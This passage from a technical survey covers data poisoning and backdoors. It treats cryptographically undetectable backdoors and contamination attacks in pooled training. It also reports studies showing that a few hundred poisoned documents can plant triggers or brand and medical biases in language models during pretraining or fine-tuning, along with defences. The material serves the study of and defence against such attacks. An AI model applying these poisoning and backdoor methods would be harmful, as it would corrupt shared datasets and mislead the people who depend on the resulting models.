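The assumption failed for one attack with a poison rate of 5% when the models were trained on half of the dataset. That half already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the backdoor was close to zero. The method worked when the models were trained on 30% of the data instead. A high poison rate can thus hide a backdoor from this test until the operator uses a smaller sample.

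Training 100,000 large language models is infeasible. An attacker could also choose a trigger weaker than the strongest natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then flag the trigger rather than the natural feature, but an operator would still want the planted records removed from the pool.

### Backdoors that cryptography hides

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a more powerful attacker. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company plants a backdoor and, for a fee, tells applicants how to guarantee approval by making small changes to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one.

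The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a possible signature and overrides the model's normal decision if the signature is valid. A bank that only queries the model can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because it would have to forge a signature. This requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A bank that inspects the model's parameters may notice the signature check but still can't trigger the backdoor.

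The second construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that sees all the parameters and the training data. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a type of model with one hidden layer. Training starts by drawing random vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ, which then stay fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ:

decision on x = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The dishonest company runs the normal algorithm on the correct data but draws the vectors from a different distribution. They look like ordinary random vectors, but the inner product of each one with a secret vector is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the secret vector to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and so reverses the decision.

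To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. That problem is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that finding these vectors is hard, but much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions.

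The assumption still stands as of December 2026. A claimed quantum attack on Learning With Errors, a closely related problem, failed in April 2024 when other researchers found a bug that its author couldn't fix (Schneier on Security, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, 2024). In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for *structured* lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm gains an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use. The backdoor relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices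 and that some of its other results strengthen the case for their security.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction's proof covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which excludes pre-trained models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice version, someone without the key can find more powerful manipulations than the key provides.

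Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values to m. The attacker generates the matrix together with a secret vector that the matrix maps almost to zero, so adding this vector to an input changes the input greatly but barely changes the output. No test, however much computing power it uses, can distinguish the dishonest model from an honest one with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. This is 1% for a million input values compressed to 100. The hiding needs no cryptographic assumption, but one is needed to ensure that others can't find very different inputs with nearly the same output.

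### Which case a data operator is in

In both constructions that hide a backdoor from full inspection, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training and leaves the data unchanged. Someone who only contributes data to a pool can't tamper with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, since statistical methods already find some poisoned records.

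Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs count as triggers, so the attacker can always make new ones and blocking them one at a time is useless. An attacker who controls only records has to teach the model this rule through labelled examples. If training can learn the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and recover it. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

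Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models memorised many of their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new lists.

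The proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. It is also about recovering the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers. In a further experiment, Kaneko's defender had no labelled examples and used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. This was enough when the trigger was up to eight strings that had to occur together, but most runs failed with ten.

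| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender examines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Existing records | A clean version of the data | Labels that each version makes plausible | Effective poison leaves a trace |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Records | No clean reference | The data | Detection needs an assumption |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second construction | Random numbers in training | All parameters and the training data | The finished model | No efficient test finds the backdoor |
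| Kaneko | Records, through their labels | All parameters and labelled triggers | The finished model | The defender can recover the trigger rule |

A data operator mostly faces attackers who control only records, and checks the data before a model exists. If the operator also runs the training and draws the random numbers, outside contributors can't use the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues or Bogdanov and colleagues. These constructions become possible if the operator hires another company to train the model, starts from a model that somebody else trained, or has an insider who can change the training code. If the operator hires a company, proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data isn't enough. The proof must also cover the random numbers, which Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the operator could supply itself.

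Whether the operator has a clean reference depends on the pool. A hospital group may have a carefully checked archived release to compare later versions against. The operator of an open web crawl usually has no such reference for most of its pages, so it must rely on assumptions about what poison looks like. Kaneko's result helps this operator only after someone has found working triggers, for instance while investigating an attack.

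## Experiments with one dishonest member in a small pool

The theorems describe worst cases and don't show how much one member of a small group can achieve by falsifying part of its records before an ordinary neural network trains on the pool. Hayes and Ohrimenko introduced contamination attacks at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, with experiments in which ten parties pooled their records on a trusted server.

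### A server that releases the joint model only if it helps

Each party holds training records and a separate validation set for measuring accuracy on records outside the training data. The parties agree on the training code, check it for hidden functions, and send their training and validation records to the server. The server trains a joint model on all the parties' training records and a local model on each party's training records alone. It then tests both models on each party's validation set and gives that party the joint model if it makes fewer errors, or the local model otherwise.

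This rule gives every party a reason to send useful data. If a party sent noise, the joint model might do worse than the local ones, in which case the others would never receive it. A dishonest party therefore has to plant its false link while keeping the joint model better overall than any model its victims could train alone.

In the mortgage example, the dishonest bank chooses an attribute, a label and how many records to poison. It starts with applicants it rejected and changes only the attribute, so that a rejected man becomes a rejected woman. If it needs more records, it takes accepted applicants and changes both the attribute and the label. If the bank rejected 400 of its 2,000 applicants, up to 400 poisoned records show the true outcome of a real application with one field altered. A reviewer who checks whether those outcomes fit the applicants' finances will find nothing wrong. The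 bank does not need to know the other banks' data or the model's parameters.

### Results at a poison rate of 5%

Hayes and Ohrimenko used three public datasets. With Adult, the model predicted one of four education levels from personal records. With Credit Card, it predicted default from clients' payment histories. News20 contains newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The attack success rate here is the share of validation records with the chosen attribute that received the attacker's label.

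| Dataset | False link | Success rate without poison | Success rate at 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race "Black" → low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | Single men → default | 11% | 23% |
| News20 | The word "Computer" → baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News20 | The word "BMW" → baseball | 0% | 38% |

In all four cases the joint model was still more accurate on the validation set than a local model, so the server would have released it. Its advantage shrank as the poison rate rose. On the credit data, the attack led the model to predict default for 12 more single men in every 100, but a bank comparing only overall accuracy would still have had good reason to prefer the joint model to its own.

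The pools for Adult and Credit Card had 20,000 training records, 2,000 from each party. A poison rate of 5% is 1,000 records, so a single dishonest party had to falsify half of its records. On News20, it had to falsify about 537 of its 1,075 posts. An employee who altered a few dozen records would stay far below this rate, but someone who controlled the party's whole export could reach it. Poisoned records can also make up much more than 5% of the targeted group. If 2,000 records in the pool genuinely had the attribute, 1,000 poisoned ones would make up a third of the group.

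These success rates are averages over 50 random divisions of each dataset. Higher rates are possible, because the attacker didn't try to find the most damaging records. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attack on naive Bayes classifiers, the type used in early spam filters. The poison strengthens the link between a sensitive attribute and the label and weakens the links between the other attributes and the label. With an unlimited budget, this attack is guaranteed to make the classifier as unfair as possible, but no member of a pool has an unlimited budget.

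### Why simple checks fell short

Hayes and Ohrimenko tried three simple checks that an operator might think of first. One was to measure the model's precision separately for each label. A false link makes the model assign the attacker's label too often, so precision for that label should fall. On Adult, it fell clearly at a poison rate of 10%, but the drop faded at lower rates. On News20, which has 20 topics, precision varied too much between labels for the check to be reliable. Even a clear drop doesn't reveal which attribute the attacker used.

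Another check compared the parties' data directly. A chi-square test measures how much the frequencies of an attribute's values differ between two parties, and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of records came from the same distribution. When the dishonest party had altered 1% of its records, the p-values were between 0.30 and 0.40, similar to those for two honest parties. They fell well below 0.05 when it had altered more than 5%, or 100 records.

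The test should therefore have caught the Adult attack in the table, where the dishonest party altered half of its records. Hayes and Ohrimenko reject it as a general defence for other reasons. Real banks and hospitals serve different people, so many honest pairs would fail the test too. It is practical only if the dataset has few attributes or the operator already suspects a particular attribute, and it doesn't work on text, where most words are rare. It also ignores the label, so a party might pass if it changed which outcomes the attribute went with but kept the attribute's overall frequency constant. The test still seems worth running when an operator's members are alike, such as branches of one company.

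The remaining check was to leave out one party at a time, train a model on the others' records and test it on the missing party's. A model trained on clean data should do badly on falsified records. Hayes and Ohrimenko found almost no difference between honest and dishonest parties when the falsified records made up 1–8% of the training set. This is surprising if the percentage refers to the whole pool, as it does elsewhere in their paper, because 8% of the pool would be 1,600 of the dishonest party's 2,000 records. The check also requires an extra training run for every party.

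### Training the model to hide where a record came from

Their own defence leaves all the records in the pool and tries to stop the joint model from learning anything found in only some parties' records. It doesn't try to identify the dishonest party.

The server trains a second model, g, alongside the joint model f. For each training record, f outputs a probability for every label. From these probabilities alone, g guesses which party sent the record. Training improves g's guesses, while it adjusts f both to predict the labels well and to make g guess badly. If f has learned that single men default, it predicts default more often on the records of the dishonest party, which contain many such men. That helps g to recognise the party, so f can do better on its combined objective by dropping the link. The server doesn't need to know which attribute, label or party the attack involves. In symbols,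 it solves

min over f, max over g of c·L_g − L_f

L_f is the average log-probability that f gives to the correct label, and L_g is the average log-probability that g gives to the correct party. Both are higher when predictions are better. The constant c sets how much hiding the party matters compared with predicting the label. Hayes and Ohrimenko used c = 3.

Their theorem concerns the ideal outcome of this contest. Let Q be the party that sent a record, F the joint model's output and Z the contamination. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The theorem is:

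H(F | Z) = H(F) whenever H(Q | F) = H(Q) and H(Z | Q) = 0

The condition H(Z | Q) = 0 means that the party fully determines the contamination. The condition H(Q | F) = H(Q) means that the model's output is independent of the party. The output must therefore also be independent of the contamination, which is the conclusion, H(F | Z) = H(F).

Both conditions are hard to meet. H(Z | Q) = 0 makes sense if Z is a trend in a party's data as a whole. If Z describes individual records, the condition fails for a party that falsifies half of them, because knowing which party supplied a record doesn't reveal whether it is false. Hayes and Ohrimenko point out that a model may be unable to hide the party completely and still predict as well as possible, since the party may be relevant to the right answer. Training may also stop short of the ideal solution.

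With poison rates of 10% on Adult and Credit Card and 5% on News20, the defence cut the attack success rate substantially, and the defended joint model had the highest validation accuracy of the models compared. On Adult, the success rate stayed close to that of a local model trained on clean records, whatever the poison rate.

Hayes and Ohrimenko also spread a fixed amount of poison, 5% or 10% of the Adult pool, over several dishonest parties, using a variant that pushes g towards giving every party the same probability. The defence still reduced the success rate when seven of the ten parties were dishonest, but at a poison rate of 5% each of the seven had falsified only about 143 of its 2,000 records. The experiment tests whether an attacker can evade the defence by spreading the poison thinly. It doesn't cover seven parties that each falsify half their data.

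None of these attackers adapted to the defence. A reviewer for NIPS (2018) raised this objection, and Hayes and Ohrimenko answered that training the two models against each other has convergence guarantees. The reviewer replied that convergence depends in practice on the choice of c. Because g receives only f's predictions, a party might also evade it by adding other falsified records to balance the poisoned ones, so that its data as a whole received the usual mix of predictions.

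### What hiding costs members whose data really differ

A hospital with older patients should get different predictions from one with younger patients, and a model whose predictions hide which hospital a record came from may lose this difference. Hayes and Ohrimenko tested for this on clean data by dividing the Adult dataset among nine parties by occupation. The defence lowered validation accuracy only slightly, from 71.5% to 70.9%. Another model could identify a record's party from the predictions 64.2% of the time without the defence and 19.3% of the time with it, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

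The cost can be much higher. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, studied models that must treat two social groups alike, but their theorem applies equally to two members of a pool. If a model's yes-or-no predictions are independent of which member a record came from, the error rates for members A and B satisfy

error_A + error_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

where p_A and p_B are the true shares of positive cases. Suppose 30% of the patients at one hospital have a disease and 10% at another. The model must predict the disease for the same share r of patients at both. Its error rate is then at least the distance from r to 30% at one hospital and from r to 10% at the other. Whatever r is, the two add up to at least 20 percentage points, so one hospital has an error rate of 10% or more. Partial hiding softens the limit. If the model may predict the disease 5 points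 more often at the first hospital, the two error rates need only add up to 15 points.

This harm affects honest members even when nobody attacks, and it may not show in the average. Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can stay small while error for a minority group is large. The 0.6 points on Adult are an average over nine occupational groups, and some may have lost more. The release rule limits the damage by giving a hospital its local model back if the joint model serves it badly, but that hospital then gains nothing from joining the pool.

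Hiding the source more strictly, so that features don't distinguish the hospitals at all, even among patients with the same outcome, would make matters worse. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that if the hospitals' disease rates differ, features with the same distribution at each hospital, both overall and within each outcome, carry no predictive signal. Hiding the source is therefore safest among members with similar outcome rates. If the members are alike in other respects too, they could also use the chi-square test, which takes much less computation.

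### One model for each member

The same share of a pool can do far more harm with a different kind of poison. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) studied 20 data owners who train a model through secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets servers compute on data none of them can read. With one dishonest owner, backdoor attacks succeeded 100% of the time and attacks that cause targeted errors more than 83% of the time. If the owners contribute equally, each supplies 5% of the data, and at that poison rate contamination attacks succeeded on 22–38% of records. The datasets and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a gap in this direction. Honest members' records include many single men who repaid their debts, which contradict the false link in the contamination attack, but no records with the backdoor's trigger that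 could contradict the backdoor.

Chaudhari and colleagues' defence uses the vote described earlier, with one model for each owner, but the servers first discard models with low accuracy on the combined validation data. The defence reduced attack success considerably in tests with up to nine dishonest owners. It also made training one neural network 39 times faster, because the owners train their own models outside the slow cryptographic protocol.

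Voting doesn't force predictions to look the same across members, so it avoids the problem Zhao and Gordon identified. Although each model learns from only one member's records, Chaudhari and colleagues report accuracy comparable to joint training, including in many settings where the members' data differed. Members with very few records would probably lose more accuracy.

*UTrace* (2024) presents a method for tracing a poisoned prediction to the responsible data owners in private joint training. Clean-label attacks were harder to trace than attacks with false labels.

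### Models that predict a number

Many pooled datasets are used for regression, which predicts a quantity, such as a drug dose or an interest rate, rather than a class. An attacker can then give a poisoned record any number as its outcome, which allows more freedom than choosing among a few labels. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, and used data on patients, loans and house prices. Its attacks multiplied the mean squared error by up to 155.7.

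The patients were taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much of it causes bleeding and too little allows clots. With a poison rate of 20%, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients in one type of linear model. At 8%, which one of ten equal contributors could supply, it changed by about 75% for half of them. The attacker repeatedly adjusted the attributes and outcome of each poisoned record to increase the model's error. This required knowledge of the training data, but poison designed on a substitute dataset was usually about as effective.

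The international warfarin dataset pools records from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added 2% poisoned records, slightly more than an average contributor's share. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the other contributors' data. It took records from a smaller dataset of the same kind and moved each outcome to the opposite end of the permitted range, so a check for impossible doses would not have caught them. Across seven types of model, the median error rose by about 30%. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about 21%.

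A loss of accuracy on this scale should be easier to notice than a contamination attack, provided the operator knows how accurate a clean model would be. Hayes and Ohrimenko's release rule might not help, because with some 5,700 patients in the dataset, an average contributor has fewer than 100, and a model trained on so few could be worse than the poisoned joint model.

The two studies' results differed for Huber regression, a common defence that gives less weight to records far from the model's predictions. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, poisoning barely affected it, with an average error of 8.46 instead of 8.40. Jagielski and colleagues found that on house prices its error was 3.28 times that of an undefended model. The results differed because Müller and colleagues' poison had extreme outcomes and stood out, while Jagielski and colleagues designed theirs to resemble the clean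 data.

Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. It brought the error to within 1% of the clean model's. But the operator has to specify how much of the data to discard, and guessing too low leaves poison in the pool while guessing too high removes genuine patient records. Müller and colleagues therefore raised the assumed poison rate in steps until discarding more records no longer reduced the training error sharply. On the warfarin data, this brought the median error back to 8.51, compared with 8.49 without poison. The method relies on a sharp fall in error when the last of the poison is removed, so it should work less well on poison that resembles genuine data.

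### Random errors and chosen targets

For standard classifiers, the damage depends heavily on whether the attacker picks a target. In the image experiments described earlier, Khan and Abusaqer flattened each image into 784 columns of pixel values, so the results may not carry over exactly to bank or hospital records. With random wrong labels or a backdoor trigger in 5% of the images, they found:

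| Model | Accuracy lost to wrong labels: digits | Accuracy lost to wrong labels: clothing | Backdoor success: digits | Backdoor success: clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.4 points | 1.9 points | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.8 points | 5.2 points | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Random forest | 0.6 points | 0.7 points | 100% | 99.2% |

The random forest was the most accurate model on clean data and the least affected by random errors, yet the backdoor worked on it almost every time.

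The same weakness is even clearer in real tables. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, used 30 of them, with at most 2,400 labelled rows available to the model. The paper mainly tested two *tabular foundation models*, which read the labelled rows as part of their input instead of training on them. Alparslan replaced one labelled row with a copy of the row to be predicted, but with the wrong label. This reversed 53% of previously correct predictions in one model and 65% in the other, and three such rows reversed almost all of them. Copies with the correct label had almost no effect, and accuracy on other rows hardly changed.

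Alparslan also trained ordinary models on the same poisoned tables. The random forest almost always gave the wrong answer for the targeted row, while logistic regression hardly ever changed its prediction. The table above shows the opposite order for random wrong labels. A forest's trees divide the data into small groups of similar records, so scattered errors have little effect but an exact copy can dominate its group. Logistic regression fits one formula to all the records, so it is affected more by widespread errors than by a single row.

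One row in 2,400 is a poison rate of about 0.04%, far below what a dishonest member can supply. However, the attacker must know the target's details in advance, as a bank might if a former client is about to apply elsewhere. A search for duplicates of the row to be predicted would find the copy, which Alparslan deliberately made conspicuous. In an encrypted pool, the members would have to build that search into the code they agree on.

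### Federated training

In *federated training*, members keep their records and send the server only updates to the model's parameters, so the operator cannot check the records. Much of the research assumes that attackers control 20–50% of the participants or take part in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that this exaggerates the danger in large networks of phones or other devices, where the server picks a few participants at random each round. They calculate that if the server picks 10 devices out of 100, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. An attacker with five devices would be absent from 58% of rounds. When they limited attackers to 1–10% of participants, backdoors became unstable and failed on some datasets, though several still worked well on images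 and text. *XFED* (2026) argues instead that malware could infect a significant share of devices, and describes an attack in which those devices needn't communicate with each other. Random selection gives no protection to a group of ten banks or hospitals that all take part in every round. *Defending the Edge* (2025) simulated such a group and found that backdoors succeeded more than 60% of the time against one existing defence, but less than 2% of the time against its own method, which compares the models' internal representations.

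## Experiments on whether a larger dataset dilutes poison

In the ten-party experiments, a dishonest member had to falsify half of its records to reach a poison rate of 5%. Nobody who only posts web pages could supply 5% of an open crawl. Language models are trained on billions or trillions of tokens in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next token of general text. Until 2025, researchers assumed that an attack on pretraining needs a fixed share of that text, in which case adding clean data makes the attack harder and an operator can protect a pool by enlarging it. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger pool offers no protection and gives attackers more places to post.

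### Poison measured as a share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let an attacker control 0.1% of the training data. They pretrained five models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into chatbots with further training on clean data. Three of the four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product to another or to get a fact wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer. After the clean training, every attack except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect.

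For the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poison rate by factors of ten. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest rate with a clear effect. But every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the poison count fell along with the rate, and the experiment couldn't show whether the rate or the count mattered.

### 250 documents at every model size

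Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and varied the amount of clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran each setup three times, which produced 72 models.

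Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the backdoor continues ordinary text normally but produces gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

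With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
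| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If success had depended on the proportion of poisoned documents in the training data, and 250 were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, especially with 500 poisoned documents.

The earlier gibberish experiment fits this result. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% meant a million poisoned tokens, and 0.0001% meant 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. Both thresholds could lie in the same range, although the poisoned documents differed in form.

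Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution from their larger datasets. The runs with half and twice as much text address this possibility, but they cover only the two smaller model sizes and a fourfold range of clean data.

### Density, order and learning rate

Full pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming training from saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Training updates the parameters after each *batch* of records, and the researchers varied both how many batches contained poison and how much of each of those batches was poisoned. The overall poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned records the model had seen.

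The density of poison within a batch made some difference. Poisoning the model took more poisoned records when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that a certain number of updates must include poison, so packing the records into fewer updates would waste some of them. This should matter little in a web crawl, where two poisoned documents would rarely fall into the same batch.

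They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. With the same *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update, four fully poisoned batches were enough to implant the backdoor in every case. Together these batches held about 4,100 records, so the experiment gives little information about the smallest number that would work, but it does show that long training on clean data didn't protect the model. The backdoor barely affected ordinary performance, changing scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point.

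The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset in *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Here the attacker might be a contractor who supplies some of the examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

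For Llama, Souly and colleagues fitted this formula to the attack success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Both this formula and a similar one for GPT-3.5 capture how slowly the required count grows, but their exact numbers are unreliable. The GPT-3.5 formula puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 examples, well below the 50 to 90 observed, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation.

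The learning rate made a much larger difference than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 from 90 to 20. Poison worked best when it was spread randomly through the fine-tuning data. At least 100 poisoned examples placed at the end also worked if the learning rate stayed constant, but not if it fell steadily during training, as it often does. When the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced its success to almost zero. Clean data therefore weakened the backdoor far more when it came after the poison than when it was mixed in with it.

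### Brand preferences and medical misinformation

A contamination attack has no trigger, so it competes with whatever the clean data contains on the same subject. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments praising one brand over another. To measure the effect of such comments once they are in a training corpus, they pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, using 40 texts for each pair and keeping 20 others for testing.

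Each test compared the probabilities the model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's brand and to the same answer with the names swapped. Models pretrained without poison gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand in 52–55% of tests. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, first in the pretrained model and then after *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on examples of good answers to users' requests. The instruction-tuning data contained no poison.

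| Parameters | Pretrained: 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% | Tuned: 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Across all fifteen combinations of model size and poison rate, the shift in the pretrained models' preferences grows almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens, from 3 points at 26,000 tokens to between 18 and 21 points above about 2.5 million. The shift also appears to depend on the poison rate, but larger models trained on more text, so the same rate meant more poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on between 260,000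 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model had eleven times as much clean text.

The count seems to explain these shifts better than the rate does. The evidence is weaker than Souly and colleagues' because Graf and colleagues didn't set out to separate the effects of count and rate, and model size changed along with the data. The poison also repeated the same few texts. If each text was about 50 tokens long, 260,000 tokens of poison would include each one about 130 times.

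Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested poisoning in medicine, a subject with plentiful clean text. They replaced part of The Pile, a public training set for language models, with generated medical misinformation. Replacing just 0.001% of the tokens made models more likely to spread medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one attack used 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, about a million of 100 billion tokens, and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

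This effect is small given that the attack used more than twice as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, so the misinformation was mixed with a large scientific literature. These figures don't show whether adding more medical literature would have weakened the effect further.

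A small effect can still harm patients, and routine testing might not reveal it, since the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of harmful content. This protects users of the finished model but doesn't remove the poison from the training data.

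### Why more clean data may not help

Clean data should dilute poison to the extent that it covers the same subject. It can contradict a false association, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears only in the poisoned documents. Suppose 250 poisoned documents recommend a useless medicine and 750 clean ones advise against it, so that a quarter of the documents about the medicine are poisoned. In a corpus ten times as large, with the same 250 poisoned documents, there would be 7,500 clean ones about the medicine, and the poisoned share would fall to about 3%.

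This would explain why the amount of clean text had so little effect on gibberish backdoors. It fits the brand experiments less well, since web pages often mention Boeing and Airbus, though perhaps few of those pages compare the two the way the test questions did.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a fixed set of poisoned examples and then added clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment's poisoned examples, a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete name from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, users with other names ask the same question and get names from the book that are still in use.

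After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from a user named Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, the figure rose to 71.9%, but the persona remained rare for other users. They found the same pattern in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 images of digits with a white patch and the wrong label "7", then tested the patch on digits they had never poisoned. The classifier labeled 9.8% of those test images as sevens. The figure rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits used for the poison.

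In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always occurs together with the request for a bird, so the model can attribute the old-fashioned answers to either. The clean examples contain the request without the old-fashioned answers, which leaves Michael as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

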